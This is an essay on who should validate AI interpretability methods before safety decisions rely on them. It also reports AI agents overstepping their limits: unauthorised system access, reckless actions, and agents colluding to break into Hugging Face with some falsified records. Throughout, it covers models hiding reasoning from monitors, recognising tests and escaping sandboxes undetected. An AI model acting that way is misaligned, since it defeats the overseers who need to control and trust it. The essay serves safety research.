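# Who should vouch for an interpretability method before safety decisions rely on it

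## What does it mean to vouch for an interpretability method?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what a neural network computes between receiving an input and producing an output. Most testing of AI models is black-box, meaning that testers send prompts and judge the replies. Interpretability requires access to the model's internals, so it is called white-box. It could help with safety because a model could pass every behavioural test while computing something its developers would object to, and examining its internals might reveal this. Developers have begun to cite interpretability results when they decide whether to release a model. Anyone who accepts such a result also accepts the method that produced it, and the field has no agreed way to check its methods. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason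 why safety-critical industries, which cannot certify that the field's findings are valid, make little use of them.

### How the methods work

A language model converts each fragment of text into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and passes the list through dozens of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back to it. The numbers at any point in this process are the model's activations. A single activation seldom has a clear meaning, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for patterns across many activations, usually directions in the space they span, and call a pattern that corresponds to a concept a "feature". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the main families of interpretability methods.

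A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. To build one for deception, researchers collect statements labelled honest or deceptive, record the model's activations on each, and fit a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two groups. On new text, a sum above some threshold counts as a detection. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it, and the probe may depend on some other property that happens to accompany the label. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes deception probes that flag fiction and role-play. Low accuracy is even less informative, and Barez and colleagues warn against concluding from it that a property is absent, since the probe may be too crude to extract it.

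Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without choosing a concept in advance. The SAE is a second network that learns to approximate each list of the model's activations, h, as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where ĥ is the rebuilt list and z holds the strength of each dictionary entry. The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises the use of many entries. People or language models then label each entry by looking at the passages on which it is most active. An entry labelled "deception" can stay inactive on some deceptive passages because a narrower entry activates on them instead. Even when a label fits, the model's later layers may not use that direction at all.

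In circuit analysis, researchers try to find which components of a model produce a given behaviour and how those components connect. Their basic tool is activation patching. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The researcher runs the model on the same sentence about Italy, saves the internal values, then reruns the French sentence with one component's value swapped for the Italian one. If the answer moves towards "Rome", that component carries information relevant to the answer. If the answer doesn't change, the component may be irrelevant, or another pathway may duplicate its work. Repeating the swap across the model identifies a circuit, a connected set of components that appears to carry out the behaviour. This provides causal evidence, which a probe alone cannot, but the results depend on seemingly minor choices. Lan and colleagues point out that measuring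 the effect in probabilities instead of the raw scores behind them can change which components rank as important. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in behaviour.

Steering alters the computation while the model runs. Researchers average the activations on examples of a behaviour, subtract the average on examples of its opposite, and add a multiple of the difference, called a steering vector, to the activations in new conversations. A "refusal" vector makes a model refuse more or fewer requests, depending on the sign of the multiple. Steering can also test other methods, because if adding a probe's direction to the activations reliably changes the behaviour, that direction has some causal role. Vectors that work on one set of prompts often work less well on another.

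Activation verbalisers are a newer family of methods that describe activations in ordinary language (*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). One is the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Another is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic present in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). One copy of the target model turns an activation into a few paragraphs of English, a second copy turns the English back into an activation, and training rewards the pair for how closely the result matches the original. The trained versions recover 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations. The reward does not require the English to be true. Given a text about a historical dynasty, an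 explanation may get the general theme right but name a king whom the text never mentions. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) also describes such explanations as sometimes incomplete or factually wrong.

### The model, the finding and the method

Suppose a developer builds a deception probe for its current model. In testing, the probe catches 95 of 100 lies and flags none of 10,000 honest answers. Its measured sensitivity (the share of real cases it detects) is therefore 95%, and its measured false-positive rate (the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags) is 0%. A year later, the developer runs the probe on 10,000 conversations with a new model, and it flags none of them. The developer writes in the release memo that the new model shows no sign of deception.

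Several different situations would produce the same 10,000 low scores in the log, and so the same memo. The new model may be honest. It may tell lies of a kind that the probe's training examples did not include. Or it may represent lying along a different direction than the old model did, in which case the probe's scores have no particular meaning.

The memo combines three claims that need separate evidence. The claim about the model is that it is safe to release. The finding is that the model did not lie in these 10,000 conversations. The claim about the method is that this probe, applied to this model, would have fired if the model had lied. The scores support the finding only if the claim about the method holds, and nobody at the developer has tested that claim since the old model. Even if the finding is true, the model might be unsafe, because it might lie in a later conversation or do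 harm without lying.

The worry about the new model is plausible, because Barez and colleagues report that a probe or sparse autoencoder trained on one checkpoint (a saved stage of a model's training) performs worse on another checkpoint of the same model. The developer could check whether this has happened by getting the new model to produce some lies that the developer can identify for certain, then seeing whether the probe flags them. This test of the method would take perhaps a few days.

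Much of what researchers call validation concerns findings rather than methods. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the reverse engineering of a network into decomposing it, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions. A validated description is one hypothesis about one network that has survived testing. Validating it reveals little about how often the same procedure would go wrong elsewhere. Lan and colleagues describe a case where even the findings could not be compared. Two papers had their findings peer-reviewed, but there was no shared standard for their procedures. They gave contradictory accounts of the mechanism behind the same behaviour in a neural network, and it took a third paper to show that both were partly right and that differences in experimental method had made them seem incompatible.

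### Validation, assurance, accreditation and context of use

Validating a method means producing evidence that it gives correct results in a stated use. This requires ground truth, a correct answer that the tester knows independently of the method. Ground truth is scarce for language models, so researchers often create it by training a model to have a hidden behaviour and then scoring methods on whether they find it. They call such a model a "model organism".

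Assurance is justified confidence in a claim, held by someone who did not do the work behind it. An engineer may have excellent reasons to trust a probe, but a regulator who cannot see the tests, or has grounds to doubt the tester, still has no assurance. Accreditation addresses doubts about the tester. An accrediting body examines a laboratory or an evaluator and formally recognises it as competent to carry out a particular kind of test. This lets a doctor, for instance, act on a blood result without inspecting the laboratory that produced it. Accreditation presupposes a valid test, so a body that accredited interpretability auditors before anyone had validated their methods would be certifying their skill in using methods of unknown accuracy.

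Vouching for a method means declaring it fit for a context of use, which is a specific decision, type of model and set of conditions. A method can work in one context and fail in another, as Natarajan and colleagues found with a standard deception probe. They trained it on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, by contrasting the model's activations when it was told to pretend to be an honest person and when it was told to pretend to be a deceptive one. They then tested the probe on ten sets of honest and deceptive replies, using a scale where 1.0 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. The probe scored 0.984 on a game in which the model had to lie convincingly. It scored only 0.374 on a set in which the model was pressured to contradict facts it knew, meaning it tended to rate the honest replies as more deceptive. A different probe, trained on prompts about lying under pressure, scored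 0.697 on that set, though the researchers picked it after seeing the results.

*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) comes closest in the literature to a general scheme, with five tiers. Evidence must first show that a method's outputs are faithful to the model and relevant to a task. The method must then pass review by independent experts, preferably blinded and with decoy results mixed in, and give stable answers under small changes. Tests across dozens of datasets, including some with known ground truth, should then establish where the method does and does not apply. The top tier requires a prediction that later experiments confirm. Sanchez and Yu's exemplar is a decision-tree method from biology, where a laboratory can confirm that two genes interact, and they find that methods for language models have difficulty meeting some of the tiers. The requirement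 to state a method's limits carries over well to safety. The top tier is harder to transfer, because there is no equivalent laboratory experiment for confirming that a model is not deceiving us.

Four parties could vouch for a method. The developer's own researchers know the model and the method best, but they work for the company that wants to release the model. An internal red team, which tries to disprove its colleagues' claims, has much the same access and the same employer. An outside auditor has no product to release but depends on the developer, or on a law, for access to the model's internals. A standards body, which publishes agreed test procedures, could specify in advance what evidence a method needs, without examining any particular model.

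### Leads, alarms and claims of absence

How much evidence a method needs depends on how a decision uses it. The least demanding use is to suggest leads that someone then checks by other means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend natural language autoencoders for generating hypotheses, and they support their own case studies with independent evidence. For example, an explanation led them to the malformed training data behind a model's stray replies in Russian. A method that is often wrong can still do this job well, because checking exposes a false lead after some hours of an investigator's time.

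An alarm in a running system has to handle many readings, most of which nobody will check. Probes suit this job because they cost far less than having a second language model read everything. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 labelled transcripts and tested them on AI agents instructed to pursue a hidden side task during ordinary work. On the scale above, the best probe scored 0.987, against 0.977 for the best monitor that read the agents' actions without their reasoning. An imperfect alarm is still worth having, particularly alongside other monitors. Operators check what it flags and soon learn how often it is wrong, but they learn much less about what it misses. Barez and colleagues note that a monitor raises no error when its features stop tracking a concept.

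The hardest job for an interpretability method is to support a claim that a danger is absent. Policymakers are interested in this job, and *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) lists verifying the absence of dangerous mechanisms among the ways interpretability could be useful for governance. As Barez and colleagues explain, behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot show that it is missing, so looking inside the model seems to be the only route. But a clean result is only as reliable as the method's proven ability to find the danger in question. Unlike a lead or an alarm, a clean result gives investigators nothing to examine before the release goes ahead.

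One problem is coverage. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that reports "no deception circuit" after analysing 30 per cent of a model's computation, when the circuit could be in the other 70 per cent. They would have the team report which nodes and edges it searched instead. Measuring sensitivity is even harder, because it requires confirmed examples of what the method is meant to detect. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers do not yet have such examples for strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause false beliefs in order to achieve something. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice may be doing so by reflex, with no aim of misleading her, and a detector that catches this behaviour may miss strategic deception. A capable model might also learn to encode information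 in ways that resist inspection.

These objections apply most strongly to broad claims. Hollinsworth and colleagues got strong results partly by looking only for statements that the model believes to be false, leaving out misleading truths and intent. In one of their tests, two models with planted behaviours both denied having the same hidden goal, but only one was lying. The probe flagged 94 per cent of the lying denials and 3 per cent of the honest ones. Evidence like this could support a narrow claim of absence long before anyone can support a general one. The developer whose probe found nothing might then write that it flagged no direct falsehoods in 10,000 conversations, on a model in which it had just caught 90 of 100 planted lies. This claim is less reassuring than "no sign of deception", but an outsider could check it.

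## Which safety decisions already use interpretability?

By the end of 2026, AI developers were using interpretability to find leads, to trigger alarms and, more tentatively, to support claims that a danger was absent. In every case below, they also had evidence other than the interpretability result.

### Two research teams change direction

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to reverse engineer neural networks completely. In December 2026 it announced that it had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives several reasons. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is going better. Anthropic also needs help now to understand misaligned behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions), catch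 it in training and in use, and predict how training will affect it.

Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on tools for translating a model's activations into text. Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That caution makes sense because natural language autoencoders tend to invent details, and Anthropic needs other safeguards that still work when such a monitor is wrong.

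The team also helps investigate incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and a fourth in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a British government test. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models, including "motivated reasoning". Investigators can seldom tell from a log of actions whether a model engaged in motivated reasoning, because a model that had misread its instructions might leave the same log. According to Lindsey, such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking", which is why Anthropic brings in interpretability researchers.

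Google DeepMind's team made a similar turn a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes a move from ambitious reverse engineering to "pragmatic interpretability", which means working directly on problems that matter for the safe arrival of advanced AI and measuring progress empirically. Researchers who take this approach don't have an explanation of the whole network as a reason to trust a finding, so their tools need a good record when tested against ground truth.

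### Uses in release decisions and running systems

With each major model, developers publish a system card, a document that reports the model's safety tests. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a section on white-box analyses, part of which concerns reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Two sets of online notes on the card, *White-Box Interpretability* and *Section 4b*, explain the procedure. Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and picked out features for concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended). An automated pipeline sampled training transcripts, flagged those with feature activations at the 99th percentile, grouped similar ones and filtered them for worrying behaviour.

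The features helped decide which transcripts to examine, and anyone who doubted a flag could read the transcript. The procedure is therefore good for finding leads but much less useful for estimating how common deception was. If Anthropic set the percentile on the same pool of transcripts, the pipeline would flag about one reading in a hundred however the model behaved, and it would miss any misbehaviour that scored below the cut-off.

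Anthropic found other leads while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to diagnose odd behaviours, and found cases where the model apparently believed it was in a test but did not say so. They corroborated these findings with independent methods. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Behavioural tests had already found this problem, but Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware that these actions are transgressive as it takes them. This result seems more likely to change the remedy than the release decision, because a model that knowingly crosses a boundary needs different training from one that fails to notice it.

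*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts the nearest thing to evidence of absence, a test of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model took the misaligned action in none of the 100 scenarios that Anthropic had built to tempt it, but its output expressed suspicion of a test in over 80 per cent of them, so it might have behaved well only because it treated the scenarios as tests. Anthropic's researchers looked for directions in the activations that might carry this suspicion, such as the difference between a sentence introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real scenario. When they steered the model away from those directions, it expressed suspicion less often. With some directions it also took the misaligned action in up to 8 or 9 per cent of scenarios, though most settings gave between 0 and 5 per cent. Steering along random directions had neither effect.

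This result could have changed the release decision, because the original score of zero would have offered no reassurance if the steered model had misbehaved in half the scenarios. Even in the worst setting, the steered model did no worse than the previous model, which had scored about 11 per cent. Anthropic concluded that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. How reassuring this is depends on whether steering removed the model's suspicion that it was being tested. The steered model voiced suspicion less often, but this is only partial evidence, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

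Anthropic later tried to measure Mythos Preview's unspoken awareness that it might be in a test. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a page of notes on the model's system card, white-box analysis indicated such awareness in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main behavioural test suite. Anthropic also suppressed the internal signs of this awareness to see whether the model's behaviour changed, as Yalvaçer explains in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*.

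Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that interpretability can go much further in this role. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), he rejects an argument he once accepted, that interpretability is the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He thinks it may well "*demonstrate* misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry's *Whatever the Odds*, 2026). He still values it as one of several layers of defence, provided it tends to fail in different cases from the others.

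OpenAI's clearest use of interpretability is to stop unsafe answers while a model is still writing them. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduces "activation classifiers", in effect probes, that can do this in sensitive domains for Sol and Terra, two of the three GPT-5.6 models. According to the security vendor NeuralTrust, a suspicious reading pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it. The essay *Rogue AI agents* says the classifiers inspect every token, or fragment of text, that the model produces.

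Here a single reading has an immediate effect, and a false alarm does little harm, since users can retry a blocked request on a less capable model. The classifiers also bear on a larger decision, OpenAI's release of the GPT-5.6 models, which it rated "High" for both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk. OpenAI justified the release by pointing to barriers at each step towards severe harm. These barriers include the classifiers, training the model to be safe, scanning certain conversations as they happen, and searching for unsafe patterns across conversations. If the classifiers miss more than OpenAI believes, it based the release on weaker barriers than it thought.

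OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) summarises mostly black-box evidence for the company's next flagship model. It emphasises behavioural evaluations, security controls and monitoring that includes the model's written reasoning. OpenAI adds that its results show the importance of developing ways to audit alignment beyond that reasoning.

| Job | Use | Method | Decision | Could the result change it? | Other evidence |
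|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | Mythos Preview training | Sparse autoencoder features | Which transcripts to examine | Yes, directly | The transcripts themselves |
| Lead | Opus 4.6 audit | Natural language autoencoders | How to explain odd behaviour before release | Yes, after corroboration | Independent methods |
| Lead | Mythos 5 assessment | Interpretability analyses | How to judge and correct reckless actions | The remedy more than the release | Behavioural tests |
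| Lead | Anthropic's incident investigations | White-box analysis | Which cause to address | Yes | Records of what the model did |
| Alarm | GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra | Probes | Whether to stop an answer | Yes, within moments | Safety training and conversation scans |
| Alarm | Anthropic's production monitors | Tools that turn activations into text | Whether activity needs attention | Yes, but not as the primary defence | Outputs and written reasoning |
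| Absence | Sonnet 4.5 assessment | Steering | Whether to trust a clean test score | Yes, had misbehaviour risen sharply | Random steering and the previous model's score |

### Why developers want more of it

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, explains in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers commonly have one AI model monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. Written reasoning is the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

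In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented the models' lack of control as a reason for confidence in monitoring. By November, OpenAI's researchers expected models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grew more intelligent. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied two rough proxies for this difficulty. The first is how well a model can solve problems without writing down its reasoning, which improves with some architecture changes and as the underlying model gets better at predicting text. The second is how far a model can control what it writes, which can increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text from other models. Developers do most of these things to make models more capable, so they cannot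 easily avoid making the models harder to monitor.

AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 25 expert interviews, warned of this in May. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without any written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when AISI told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this without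 being told to.

Another AISI experiment used a monitor that had access only to a model's actions. In the weakest of several simulated sandboxes (closed environments that restrict what a model can reach), Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. The 45 per cent figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused to try, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

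The developers' own reports indicate that newer models are becoming harder to monitor. Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, according to 凤凰网. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Most of the worrying results came from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and the company has seen no sign that the model hides coded messages in ordinary text. Lindsey notes that Anthropic finds Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without verbalising its reasoning.

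This makes favourable results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI's other evaluations also suggest that Astra is better aligned. But if the flags depended partly on written reasoning, a model that revealed less of its misbehaviour there would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better. OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

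Models that recognise tests cause a similar problem for evaluations before release. In 96 per cent of runs of one AISI test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that agents write noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor is watching. A developer that cannot tell whether a model behaves well only because it is being observed has an obvious reason to look inside the model, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5.

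However, the same decline makes white-box methods harder to check. Researchers can compare a model's statement that it suspects a test with what a probe or verbaliser finds in the activations. They lose that comparison when the model suspects a test without saying so, which is when they most need the method.

### What the Hugging Face investigators used

Demand also comes from a run of incidents. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) lists several from 2026 involving agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the best documented case, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

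Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws mainly on more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' actions and unedited written reasoning. Neither source comes from model internals. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's own 51-page report for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic", and found none of them in either.

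The investigators used black-box evidence to reconstruct the order of events. They concluded that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The agents had written at length about their aims. OpenAI believes that its current monitor of written reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

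Still, the evidence had weaknesses. There was so much of it that the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained falsified records, all on a small scale. 凤凰网 reports that METR found no evidence of successful tampering with the reasoning itself. Even so, inferring the agents' motives from what they wrote assumes that they wrote candidly. Measuring their activations might have tested this assumption independently.

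Nobody outside OpenAI could make such measurements afterwards. METR could not even send prompts to the main model involved, an internal research model, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. Today's methods might not have worked anyway. Nanda and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most existing techniques work poorly with large models, complex environments, agents and long written reasoning, and this incident involved all of these. Henry points out that storing everything a model computes is not feasible for a developer, and suggests running probes for chosen concepts while the model works. The developer would then have to choose and validate the probes in advance, without knowing what an incident would look like.

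## Do the methods recover circuits and features that are known in advance?

The two contradictory papers that Lan and colleagues describe were about one of the simplest networks in interpretability research. It has one hidden layer, and its only task is to output the product of two elements of a mathematical group. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) uses the group S₅ as its main example. The 120 elements of S₅ are the ways of reordering five objects, and the product of two reorderings is the result of doing one after the other. The network has only 14,400 possible inputs, so anyone can run it on all of them and know its behaviour completely.

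Researchers still disagreed about the mechanism. Chughtai and colleagues concluded in 2023 that such networks represent each element as a matrix and in effect multiply the matrices. A year later, Stander and colleagues studied the same model and task and argued that the network sorts elements into blocks called cosets and works out which block contains the answer. Wu and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed. The network learns a small set of vectors, and the matrices that Chughtai's team noticed only rearrange these vectors. This explains much of what each team had seen.

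Wu's team tested the three explanations by converting them into proofs. They wrote a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation of how it works, then calculates an accuracy that the network is certain to reach. A wrong explanation cannot make the program overstate the accuracy, but it will make the guarantee weak or slow to compute. Using the new explanation, the program guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks trained on S₅, three times faster than trying every input. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. For the other 55 per cent, the new explanation may be incomplete, or the proof technique may be too crude.

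So neither peer review nor complete knowledge of a network's behaviour was enough to establish its mechanism. To learn whether a method finds real mechanisms, researchers have to test it on networks whose mechanisms they already know.

### Null tests

The easiest answer to know in advance is that a system lacks the mechanism in question. In a null test, researchers run a method on such a system, for example a network with random weights. If the method detects a mechanism anyway, its results on real networks are suspect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found regions of its brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs.

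The best-known early null test in AI concerned saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly determined a network's answer. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues randomised the networks' weights and found that some maps still looked plausible. Probes have a similar weakness. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a probe that could partly separate positive from negative film reviews using the activations of an untrained language model. This is possible because random layers scramble the words of a review without destroying the information in them.

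Sparse autoencoders did badly in two larger tests. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained them on Pythia language models of 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with randomised weights. A language model described each sampled dictionary entry based on passages that activated it. The researchers scored each description by whether a language model could use it to tell which words in other passages activated the entry. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scoring method can produce low scores, since they fell almost to chance in a control where each word's representation was fresh noise every time the word appeared.

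A random network still receives real text, so an autoencoder entry that activates only on the word "Tuesday" will get an accurate description whether or not the network has learned anything about Tuesdays. Heap and colleagues found that entries from random networks tended to respond to one or a few words, while those from the trained model became less tied to particular words in later layers. The autoencoders had therefore picked up a real difference between the networks that the standard score did not reflect.

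In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder. In one version they fixed the dictionary directions at random values, and in another they did the same with the patterns that determine when each entry activates. In a third, they let the directions move during training, but only within a set distance of their random starting points. These partly random autoencoders did almost as well as normal ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on an automated test of how well labels written by a language model fit the entries, 0.69 against 0.72 for picking out known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits to the model's answers.

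The third version is a lenient baseline because it lets each direction turn by up to about 37 degrees, which leaves room for real learning. Even so, the results make it hard to treat a good score as evidence that an autoencoder has found the features a model uses. This matters little for Anthropic's search of training transcripts, where someone could read whatever the features flagged, but it would matter a great deal to a developer who argued that a model was safe because its "deception" feature had stayed inactive.

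A null test can also strengthen a finding. For example, Anthropic's random steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 made it less likely that the company's main result came merely from disturbing the model. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that passing a null test is a low bar. Passing shows that a method responds to something training put in the model. It doesn't show whether the method describes that thing correctly.

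### Building networks with known circuits

To check whether a description is correct, researchers need a network whose mechanism they chose themselves. They can build one with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. The program uses only operations that a transformer can carry out, such as looking up earlier words that match the current one. Tracr assigns each variable its own directions in the activations. It then converts each lookup into an attention head, the component that moves information between words, and each calculation into a feed-forward layer. The programmer knows what every weight is for because the network isn't trained.

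A method might succeed on a compiled network only because the network's concepts don't overlap, whereas trained networks crowd many concepts into the same directions. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers that are meant to look more like ordinary ones. It starts with circuits from Tracr and assigns each step of a program to a component of an untrained network. During training, it repeatedly takes a component's value on one input and inserts it while the network processes another, then rewards the network if its output changes as the program's would after the same swap. It also penalises any change caused by swapping components outside the circuit. Training without this penalty failed to produce the intended circuits.

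Scoring a method is simple when the circuit is known. Suppose the circuit uses 10 of a network's 100 connections, and a method returns 12 connections, of which 8 are correct. Its precision, the share of returned connections that belong to the circuit, is 8/12, or 67 per cent. Its recall, the share of the circuit that it found, is 8/10, or 80 per cent. The share of all connections classified correctly is a poor measure, because this method scores 94 per cent and a method that returned nothing would score 90 per cent.

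Most methods give every connection an importance score and return those above a threshold. With a lower threshold, the same method might return 30 connections that include all 10 correct ones, raising recall to 100 per cent but cutting precision to 33 per cent. A researcher who wants to rule out a dangerous pathway should prefer the lower threshold, and one who wants to explain the behaviour might prefer the higher one. To compare methods without fixing a threshold, researchers often calculate the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct connection scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. It is 1.0 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guesswork.

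ACDC deletes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal matters. On *InterpBench*, it found the true circuits much better than an older method that learns which parts to mask, and it was statistically indistinguishable from a version of edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping the value on each connection, which takes far less compute than making every swap. This comparison helps in choosing between methods, and it would have been hard to make on a network with an unknown circuit.

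### Planting features and checking the benchmarks

Sparse autoencoders take activations as input, so researchers can test them without building a network. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate artificial activations from 16,384 planted features, each a direction in a 768-dimensional space. For each sample, they draw a set of active features, about 34 on average, give each a strength, and add up the directions. Some features are common, but most are rare. Many are arranged in trees, where a feature can be active only when its parent is, as a feature for "golden retriever" would require the one for "dog". The autoencoder receives only the sums and must recover the directions from them.

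These conditions favor autoencoders, whose design assumes that features are directions that add up, which is true here by construction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scored each dictionary entry by how well its activity matched that of its closest planted feature, using F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 when both are perfect. The best type of autoencoder reached about 0.88. Simple probes averaged 0.974, but they had the advantage of training on the correct answers. Another type of autoencoder rebuilt the activations most accurately but was poor at finding the features.

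Korznikov's team ran a harder test, planting 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and counting how many each of four types of autoencoder recovered. When all features were equally common, one type recovered 99.9 per cent and the other three almost none, although those three accounted for about 67 per cent of the variance in the activations. When the features ranged from common to very rare, which is more realistic, the best type recovered 43 per cent and the other three 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

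The two tests look less contradictory given that they average over different things. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso average over the autoencoder's own entries, so an autoencoder that tracks the common features well and ignores the rest can score highly. Korznikov and colleagues average over the planted features, so their score falls with every feature the autoencoder misses. Their measure is more relevant to a claim that a danger is absent. Planned sabotage, for example, is presumably rare in the data developers train autoencoders on, so an autoencoder could easily miss its feature.

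Planted features can also reveal faults in the benchmarks. Researchers usually use SAEBench, a suite of tests that run on real language models, to compare autoencoders. Nobody knows the true features of those models, so the tests measure indirect signs of quality. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited the suite, which he had helped create. He ran versions of three of its tests on 35 autoencoders trained on artificial activations, then checked whether the scores agreed with how well each autoencoder recovered the planted features.

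One test, spurious correlation removal, begins with a deliberately biased classifier, such as one trained on data in which all the doctors are men. Researchers delete the autoencoder entries most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. Chanin built a perfect autoencoder from the planted features, and it scored lower on this test than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Scores on another test, at its standard setting, had essentially no correlation with feature quality. On a real language model, autoencoders scored lower on some versions of both tests the longer they were trained. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using these tests.

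The most reliable test in the audit checks whether a probe can identify a concept from only a few dictionary entries, and it uses 113 datasets, up from 5 in an older version. The older version agreed reasonably well with the planted features but was too easy. Almost every autoencoder scored above 0.99 on the simplest tasks, while the average match between their directions and the planted ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. When Chanin compared autoencoders that differed in a single setting, only seven of 34 measures distinguished them with confidence, so a small lead that a developer cites on SAEBench may be noise. Four of those seven measured only how well the autoencoder rebuilt the activations.

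### Faithfulness in ordinary models

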